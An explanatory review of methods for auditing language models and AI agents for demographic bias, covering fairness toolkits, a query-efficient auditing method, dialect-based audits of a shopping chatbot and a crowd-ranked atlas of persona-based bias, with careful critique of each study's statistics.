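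*LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a package for practitioners who write Python, and neither paper describes a graphical interface, so non-programmers have no obvious way to use it. A shortcut called AutoEval needs only a few lines of code, but it skips an important decision. It searches the prompts for words that refer to a protected group and, if it finds any, calculates the paired metrics without checking whether the replies *should* differ, so sensible medical advice could look like unfairness. The search can also miss a prompt that identifies Maria only by name, unless someone adds names to the word list.

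The auditor must also choose a fairness threshold, and Bouchard recommends consulting experts and affected communities about it. The toxicity and stereotype scores come from classifiers, which can be biased themselves, as Perspective was. Bouchard read the highest, lowest and borderline results and found no systematic failures, but he didn't measure the error rates.

### What non-programmers can use instead

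Several newer tools have the interface that LangFair lacks, but they do not let users choose a fairness metric for text. *LLM BiasScope* (Ghosh and Werner, 2026) comes closest. The user types a prompt in a browser and sees two models' replies side by side. One classifier marks each sentence as biased or unbiased, another labels the type of bias, and charts compare the totals. The user can choose the models and the prompt, but not what counts as bias.

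That decision is less settled than the charts suggest. In one test, Ghosh and Werner checked whether candidate classifiers gave the more stereotyped of two sentences a higher score. The classifier they chose did so at most 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They chose it because it correctly classified 85% of 1,000 sentences in a second test. The classifier that had won the first test labeled every sentence in the second one biased. The two tests evidently measure different things, and a user who sees "10% biased" can't tell which one it refers to.

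The second test also implies that the chosen classifier wrongly flags about 8% of unbiased sentences. In a demonstration with three prompts, it flagged 2.6%, 10.6% and 28.2% of one model's text and none of the other's. The two lower figures could be mostly false alarms, though the lack of any flags for the other model suggests that false alarms may be rarer in chatbot replies. Ghosh and Werner present the demonstration only as an illustration. Their other tests cover the classifiers and the tool's speed, but not what users understand.

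*FairAgent* (2025) is a web tool in which a language model suggests fairness metrics, and the user can accept them or select others. But the metrics apply to a model trained on a data set that the user uploads, such as a table of loan applications, not to generated text.

Other tools let people define quality for themselves but don't deal specifically with fairness. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Daly and Santillán Cooper, 2025) describes an IBM tool in which users write and test criteria for a judge model. Several hundred IBM staff have used it. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) presents an interface in which users build their own ranking of language models. Ten people with substantial experience of such models tried it. Attune, the subject of *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), lets experts in a field adjust how a language model scores text by editing criteria or giving examples. In its study, eight people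 from healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation each spent 35 to 40 minutes on a task from their own field. They usually checked the scoring criteria at the start and rarely returned to them. An auditor who worked this way might refine the scores for "professional tone" without noticing that the criterion penalises a dialect.

None of these tools lets a non-expert auditor start with a concern about a chatbot's replies and find a fairness metric that fits it. Verheyden and colleagues tested whether people understood the metrics in FairAware, but a similar test for generated text would first need a tool that offers a choice of metrics for such text.

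### BAFA: measuring a gap with fewer queries

Once an auditor has chosen a metric, she may need thousands of replies to calculate it. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, present a method called BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor) that reduces this number. It applies to models that give scores, such as a filter that rates how toxic a comment is. For each group, the AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The disparity is the difference:

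Gap = AUC for group A − AUC for group B

The auditor needs a pool of comments with known groups and correct labels, and BAFA then works in a loop:

1. It sends a small, balanced sample to the target model and records the scores.
2. It trains two surrogates, which are copies of a much smaller language model, to give nearly the same scores on that sample. Within that limit, it pushes one surrogate towards the largest possible gap between the groups and the other towards the smallest. Suppose they give gaps of 0.20 and 0.02. The true gap probably lies between these bounds.
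3. It looks for comments on which the surrogates disagree most. If one surrogate scores a comment 0.9 and the other 0.2, the target model's score will rule out at least one of them, so BAFA sends that comment next.
4. It retrains the surrogates on the larger sample and repeats the search. When the bounds have narrowed to, say, 0.13 and 0.09, it reports the midpoint, 0.11, with a margin of 0.02.

Hartmann and colleagues compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which draws comments at random from each group. The table shows how many queries each method needed to bring its average error below a chosen limit.

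| Target model | Error limit | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier with a planted bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Toxicity classifier with a planted bias | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The most impressive reduction in queries, a factor of 41, comes from a classifier that the researchers had deliberately made very biased, with a gap of about 0.14. On GPT-4.1-mini, the more realistic test, the reduction was a factor of five at the strict limit. The true gaps there were only about 0.02 to 0.045. Guessing that there was no gap would have been accurate to within 0.05 without any queries, so the last row is weak evidence of BAFA's usefulness. The strict limit of 0.02 is also as large as the smallest gap.

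The researchers knew the true gap, so they could also see when the error fell below the limit. A real auditor would have to rely on the bounds. The bounds contained the true gap more than 95% of the time for the toxicity classifier, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which differs more from the surrogates. In the GPT-4.1-mini test, BAFA was also less accurate than random sampling for roughly the first 100 queries.

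BAFA uses fewer queries but more computing power, because it retrains the surrogates in every round. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with their aim of helping auditors who have few resources. They call BAFA "not yet a finished tool" that independent auditors could readily use, and say it needs support for more metrics, clear displays of uncertainty and an interface operated by clicking or dragging. BAFA wouldn't help with the nurses' letters until somebody had turned them into scores and decided what the correct scores were.

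### Asking as Maria instead of about her

In all the tests of the nurses' letters, a manager asks about Maria. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests miss how a model treats Maria when she is the user. A model could write equally good letters about her and Mark but give her more timid advice when she asks how to negotiate her pay. Their alternative, situated interaction auditing, keeps the request the same and varies what it reveals about the person asking. This matters more as chatbots remember users, because a name Maria mentioned once can affect later replies.

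A user can reveal an identity through a name, a dialect or writing style, or by stating it outright. Abeliuk and colleagues recommend measuring how rich the language of the model's reply is, how confident and warm it sounds, what information it includes, whether the stated facts change, and any number it recommends. They also advise choosing the measures in advance.

As a demonstration, they asked three models for advice in Spanish on nine subjects, beginning each request with a Chilean name. Across all subjects, the effects were small and mostly not significant. The clearest differences were in employment advice. GPT-4o mini used more positive language for people with upper-class names, by about half a standard deviation, and more hedging for people with lower-class names. Qwen-2.5 was more positive towards people with lower-class names, and a newer Qwen model showed no significant difference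 in tone. The size of the employment effect is uncertain because it was the most striking of nine subjects and the researchers didn't correct their tests jointly for all the subjects, models and measures. The study is better evidence that such audits are feasible than that models generally favour either class.

The results of such an audit also depend on how the auditor signals identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and direct statements such as "User is a Black male", and found that they led to inconsistent conclusions. Abeliuk and colleagues are not surprised by this, because each signal carries different information. A single signal can also carry several meanings. In Chile, for example, the name María Quispe suggests both ethnicity and social class.

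### Dialects and text altered by machines

Dialect is hard to vary without changing something else. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) examines a data set that pairs tweets in African American English with versions that crowd workers rewrote in Standard American English. The workers also made the tweets more formal and removed many swear words, although they had been told to leave most of these in. If a model rates the original author more harshly, the cause may be the swearing rather than the dialect. Harvey and colleagues also warn against using a language model to do the rewriting, because such models exaggerate dialects and imitate groups as outsiders see them.

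Harvey and colleagues consider it best to collect prompts from people who speak the dialect. When that is too expensive, they suggest Multi-VALUE, a program that converts prompts using grammatical rules compiled by linguists. However, it left many prompts unchanged when converting them to Chicano English, which would make any unfairness look smaller, and it changed some Appalachian English prompts so much that the researchers discarded them and tried again. They therefore treat worse replies to machine-altered prompts as evidence of bias against text in African American English, but hold that only prompts written by people can provide evidence of bias against Black Americans.

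The team used Multi-VALUE to audit Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, with 720 prompts. Many of the questions had checkable answers, such as whether a jacket was machine washable, so the researchers could count mistakes instead of judging tone. Rufus made significantly more mistakes when the questions were in African American, Indian or Singaporean English. Much of the problem came from one grammatical feature. Rufus answered wrongly 6 times out of 108 when a question about a product included the verb "is", but 25 times out of 36 when the question left it out, as in "This jacket machine washable?" In those cases, it usually searched for other products instead. Anyone who can use the chatbot can run this audit.

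### The case for controlled comparisons

The Rufus result also supports the argument that controlled comparisons are easier to repeat than the more natural audits some people want. After fixing the problem, Amazon's developers could send the same pairs of questions again and see whether the gap had closed. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), researchers likewise varied only the user's stated identity, matched the replies to each prompt, and compared how often the model refused and how negative it sounded. They kept these measures simple so that others could interpret and reproduce them.

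Abeliuk and colleagues accept that holding the request constant involves a trade-off. It isolates the effect of identity, but real people from different backgrounds phrase the same request differently. If auditors collected Maria's and Mark's own questions, they would learn more about what each experiences, but if Maria got worse advice, the cause might be a vaguer question rather than her name. An auditor could use real conversations to find which differences in wording matter, then test them one at a time with matched prompts.

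## An atlas of bias in AI agents, ranked by 500 people

Most audits concern a few obvious situations, such as hiring and lending. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (November 2026), Alexander, Li and colleagues looked for bias in everyday decisions, such as where to order lunch. They collected 506 cases in which a language model made different choices when it played people of different races, genders or political views. They then asked 500 members of the public which cases most needed a review. Small decisions are worth auditing partly because companies now sell personal AI agents that shop, book and write messages for their users, so minor assumptions about a user could add up.

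### From a time-use survey to a gap

The team began with the American Time Use Survey, a government survey that sorts what Americans do all day into 465 activities across 17 domains. They removed vague or unsuitable entries and paired 268 of the rest with each of three characteristics: race (six groups), gender (male, female and non-binary) and political ideology (five groups, from very conservative to very liberal). This gave 804 pairings.

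For each pairing, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a short scenario with two reasonable options. The text was not allowed to hint at the characteristic being tested. Two researchers read each scenario without knowing which characteristic it tested. When both guessed the characteristic correctly, they discussed whether to drop the scenario, and they dropped 26 in total.

In one scenario, you are at home when somebody rattles the front door handle, and your doorbell camera shows a stranger outside. You can speak through the doorbell or set off a siren. GPT-5.4 generated 20 personas of each gender, with a name and a description of two or three sentences for each. It then chose an option as each persona.

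| Personas | Speak through doorbell | Set off siren | Siren rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 17 | 3 | 15% |
| Female | 4 | 16 | 80% |
| Non-binary | 9 | 11 | 55% |

The measure is the demographic parity difference:

Gap = highest group rate − lowest group rate = 80% − 15% = 65 percentage points

Under demographic parity, this gap would be zero. Neither option is the favourable outcome here, so the gap shows that the model portrays the groups differently, not that one group got a worse outcome.

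With groups this small, chance alone will almost always produce some gap. If every persona had a 50% chance of choosing the siren, the highest and lowest of three groups would differ by about 19 points on average. With six groups, as for race, the average would be about 28 points, so a 30-point gap means less for race than for gender. The team allowed for this by simulating groups with identical rates and keeping a case only if chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. For the doorbell case, chance would do so about 1 time in 2,000.

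### Personas written for the occasion

The method comes from *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025), which tested older models on four scenarios with 100 personas per group. GPT-4o showed significant bias in 1 of 12 tests when asked directly which group was most likely to make a certain choice, but showed bias in 11 of 12 when it played the personas. For example, 99 of 100 Asian personas followed advice to stay away from a protest, while every Black and Native American persona joined it.

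But the instruction for writing a persona includes a question about the scenario. For the doorbell case, GPT-5.4 had to describe a woman and also say what she does first when a stranger tries her door. It may therefore have described someone who would set off sirens, and the later decision just follows from that description. Li and colleagues found that, in a scenario about evacuating before a flood, GPT-4o's differences by gender and race disappeared when it wrote the personas without knowing the scenario.

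A persona-based test therefore mostly measures how a model portrays a group when asked to invent a member of it. This is still useful, particularly to researchers who test policies on simulated people. It is weaker evidence about how an agent would act for a real woman, who would seldom give it a paragraph about how women like her behave. The personas also don't form a believable population. In the flood scenario, an average of 73% of the personas defined by gender evacuated, compared with 39% of those defined by politics, although real people have both a gender and political views.

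As in the audits of chatbot advice, the result depends on how the model learns the user's identity. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or race to seven models, in 24 combinations of task and characteristic. Differences were significant in 20 combinations when the user's message stated the characteristic, in nine when the model was given earlier conversations by real people, and in one when the developer's instructions included a name typical of the group. Weeber and colleagues warn that very explicit cues may overestimate the effect, and the atlas relies on explicit cues.

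### Why 506 cases don't show how common bias is

The ratio of 506 to 804, or 63%, doesn't measure how often the model is biased in everyday decisions, because the team was searching for biased cases. The team told GPT-5.4 which characteristic to target and asked it for a dilemma that might divide the groups. If the groups didn't differ significantly, the program gave GPT-5.4 the size of the gap and prompted it to write a different scenario that would divide them more. The early screening, on about a third of the personas, removed very little because, with six or seven personas per group, one different choice makes a gap of at least 14 points, which exceeds the team's cut-off of 12.

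Each new attempt was also another chance for a fluke, and the team didn't correct the significance tests for this. With three attempts at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95³ = 14%

Even a model that treated every group alike would have produced about 115 "significant" cases from 804 pairings. The atlas has far more, so most of its disparities are probably real. But the number it contains depends on how hard the researchers searched, and Alexander and colleagues say the atlas doesn't estimate how common bias is.

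### The same assumptions in other settings and models

The atlas better shows which assumptions recur. Non-binary personas tended to choose privacy. All 20 walked to a quieter, more distant restroom at a volleyball match, and 18 of 20 waited for an enclosed window at a government office instead of using an open desk. Very conservative personas preferred paper. Only a quarter of them completed a census form online, while all personas in the other political groups did.

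Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose formal channels, such as an app or a booking system, 40% of the time across 20 cases, compared with 57% for White, Black and Asian personas. This result is less certain because it only just reached significance and the team looked at five kinds of choice. If the pattern is real, an agent acting on it might phone a clinic instead of booking online, or text a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate. A Native American user would then have fewer records to rely on in a dispute.

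Alexander and colleagues reran 306 of the cases on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. The groups came out in a broadly similar order in 93% and 94% of the cases. The models agreed on which two groups were furthest apart in only about 53%, partly because several pairs were often nearly tied.

The high figures are weaker evidence of shared stereotypes than they seem, because Gemini and Qwen both received personas that GPT-5.4 had written. If a description says that a woman raises the alarm at once, any competent model will choose the siren. To test whether Gemini and Qwen produce the same stereotypes, the team would need each model to write its own personas.

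### Turning 8,010 choices into a ranking

The public saw the same 306 cases, six for each combination of domain and characteristic. Each participant saw two cases side by side, with pictures of the options and a short description of the largest difference between groups, and clicked the one that "should be prioritized for an AI-bias review". Participants read on the screen that the differences came from AI characters. Choosing between two cases avoids a problem with rating scales, where one person's 4 may be another person's 6.

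The participants were 500 American adults recruited online. The first 199 made ten choices each and were asked to explain them, and the other 301 made 20 choices each without explanations. This gave 8,010 choices in total, and each case appeared about 50 times. But 306 cases make 46,665 possible pairs, so nobody compared most of them.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking sports teams and chatbots, deals with this by giving each case a score, s. The chance that someone picks case A over case B depends on the difference between their scores:

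P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Suppose people pick the doorbell case over a lunch case 60% of the time, and the lunch case over a bedtime case 60% of the time. A 60% chance corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, so the doorbell case scores 0.81 higher than the bedtime case. The model predicts that people would pick it over the bedtime case 1 / (1 + e^−0.81) = 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Real choices contradict one another, so the program finds the scores that best fit all of them. It also pulls every score slightly towards zero, which keeps a few lucky wins from putting a case at the top. *Identifying Terms and Conditions Important to Consumers using Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes using the model for the same reason, to get a full ranking from fewer comparisons.

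The basic model treats all judges alike. According to *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), it performs badly when some are less reliable than others, and a later version estimates each judge's reliability. But in an audit of bias, if that estimate depends on how well a judge's choices fit everyone else's, the one person who recognises a stereotype may look unreliable and count for less.

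### What people put first

On 30 pairs that the team showed repeatedly, two participants picked the same case 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Agreement this low can still reflect a preference that shows up over many choices. If 62% of people prefer one case of a pair, two random people will agree only 0.62² + 0.38² = 53% of the time.

The model placed 36 cases clearly above average and 34 clearly below. When the team shuffled the choices at random, an average of about 17 cases fell clearly above or below average, so most of the 70 probably reflect real preferences. The other 236 have no clear position, so an organisation shouldn't give much weight to the difference between 100th and 200th place.

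A case about waiting for a job interview ranked first. In it, 13 of the 20 Pacific Islander personas joined the other applicants' conversation, while every White and Asian persona sat apart. A case about whether to read a child one more page at bedtime ranked last, with 85% of very conservative personas and 40% of liberal ones choosing to read the extra page.

The domain of a case explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority, and 16 of the 17 domains had at least one case that ranked clearly high. This is a reason not to limit audits to fields that lawmakers already consider risky. People gave higher priority to decisions with higher stakes and to cases in which every persona in some group made the same choice. Such unanimity occurred in nearly half of the atlas, even though the 20 personas in a group were supposed to be different people.

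The size of the gap mattered only for political ideology, and only weakly (a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.04 for race and 0.06 for gender). This may be partly because participants saw only cases that had passed a significance test. Size might have mattered more if they had also seen gaps of 5 points. Still, an auditor who sorted these cases by gap size would get a very different list from the public's.

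### When the auditor shares the stereotype

The explanations help show why. Alexander and colleagues discarded empty, off-topic and apparently automated answers, which left 451 explanations from 88 people, covering 102 of the cases. Many participants seemed to consider whether the group was a legitimate reason for the choice and whether the result matched their expectations. The table gives the number of explanations of each kind.

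| | Result was expected | Result was unexpected, or they had no expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Group shouldn't matter | Stereotyping: 40, flagged | Arbitrary: 27, flagged |
| Group could matter | Realistic: 28, set aside | Distorted: 51, flagged |

People could flag a case because it fitted a stereotype or because it broke one. They tended not to flag a case when they found the difference believable, which is what happens when an auditor shares the model's stereotype.

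Participants had very different reactions to the doorbell case, which ranked 29th. One objected that it made women seem scared of anyone at the door, while another thought that "it definitely fits" for a woman to use the siren. In another case, male personas called a child's caregiver more often than female personas did, and a participant rejected the numbers because "Women are more attentive to children's needs for sure".

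Thirteen explanations used a stereotype to defend a result, and nine rejected a result for contradicting one. Together they make up about 5% of the explanations. They show that auditors' own stereotypes can distort their judgments, but not that those stereotypes shaped the whole ranking. Some people will also have kept such reasons to themselves.

Gender cases ranked below race and political cases overall, even when every persona in a group acted the same way. In one case, all 20 non-binary personas at a church class made their own name tags instead of taking printed ones. It ranked 276th, and one participant called the behaviour believable. People may have overlooked gender stereotypes because they shared them, but the study doesn't establish this. Greater concern about racism could explain why race cases ranked above gender cases, but not why political cases did, since participants mentioned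 stereotyping about as rarely for politics (5% of explanations) as for gender (7%).

A person who calls a difference realistic may also be right. Li and colleagues checked six of GPT-4o's differences against research on real behaviour, and all six matched it in direction. Women do evacuate more often than men, for instance. But the model's gaps were often extreme, and even a true average is a poor reason for an agent to assume something about a particular user. Realism matters to someone simulating a city's response to a flood, but much less to someone whose security app sounds the siren because she is a woman.

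Participants often confused these two questions. Despite the reminder on the screen, 45 explanations treated the AI's choices as evidence about real people. Alexander and colleagues suggest asking auditors directly whether they would want an agent to make decisions for them based on their race. This seems better than the study's question, because someone can believe that women are more cautious and still not want an app to act on that belief. Nobody has yet tested whether the new question would change the ranking.

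The problem extends beyond invented personas. In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) showed 2,179 people image searches with known biases, such as results for "doctor" that contained only white men. Some people who rated the results harmless said the images just reflected society.

### What the ranking hides

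In one case, personas chose where to go first at a fishing tournament. Most Native American personas went to the visitors' tent, while most Hispanic personas joined the crowd at the dock. One participant thought this portrayed Native Americans as less sociable. The case ranked 278th, so anyone who read only the top of the list would miss that objection.

As with a majority vote on a WeAudit report, a small group's view can vanish even if its members agree. Suppose 2% of participants are non-binary, and they pick the name tag case 90% of the time, while everyone else picks it 45% of the time. The overall rate is:

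0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.45 = 46%

The case would look less important than average. It would appear about 50 times, and only one of those judgements would come from a non-binary person, so no later analysis could recover the group's view. The ranking is also relative. Participants had to pick one case from every pair, so a low rank doesn't mean people thought a case was harmless.

Alexander and colleagues propose keeping conflicting interpretations alongside the ranking. They found opposing readings of 31 cases, a large share of the 102 that had any explanations. Unlike WeAudit's users, the participants never heard each other's arguments, so the study can't show whether the person who found the siren fitting would have reconsidered.

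They also propose recruiting people from the groups portrayed. Evidence suggests that this would change the results, but would not always reveal more harm. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, asked people to rate social media posts about their own group and about others. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders underrated the harm in posts about Asian people, but rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did.

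Kingsley and colleagues also got mixed results. When image searches showed only men, 69% of participants from marginalised genders rated them at least somewhat harmful, compared with 45% of other participants. For searches biased by race, people from marginalised races gave slightly lower ratings than white people, though the difference could be due to chance.

Members of a group also disagree, so a few recruits can't represent it. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) warns that a simple division into insiders and outsiders misses these differences. For *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 users of AI companions and let them try chatbots with an assigned race. The users disagreed about which portrayals were meaningful and which were stereotypes, and some who disliked obvious racial signals still expected culturally distinctive answers.

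Non-binary people could feasibly rank the 102 gender cases separately. Showing each case 50 times takes 2,550 choices, or about 128 people making 20 each, which would cost under $400 at the study's rate of $3 per person. Recruiting enough participants would be harder, and the burden would again fall on the people being stereotyped. Kingsley and colleagues suggest sharing such work with allies. In their study, people with friends or relatives of a marginalised gender or sexual orientation also gave higher ratings of harm, but having friends or relatives of a marginalised race made no clear difference.
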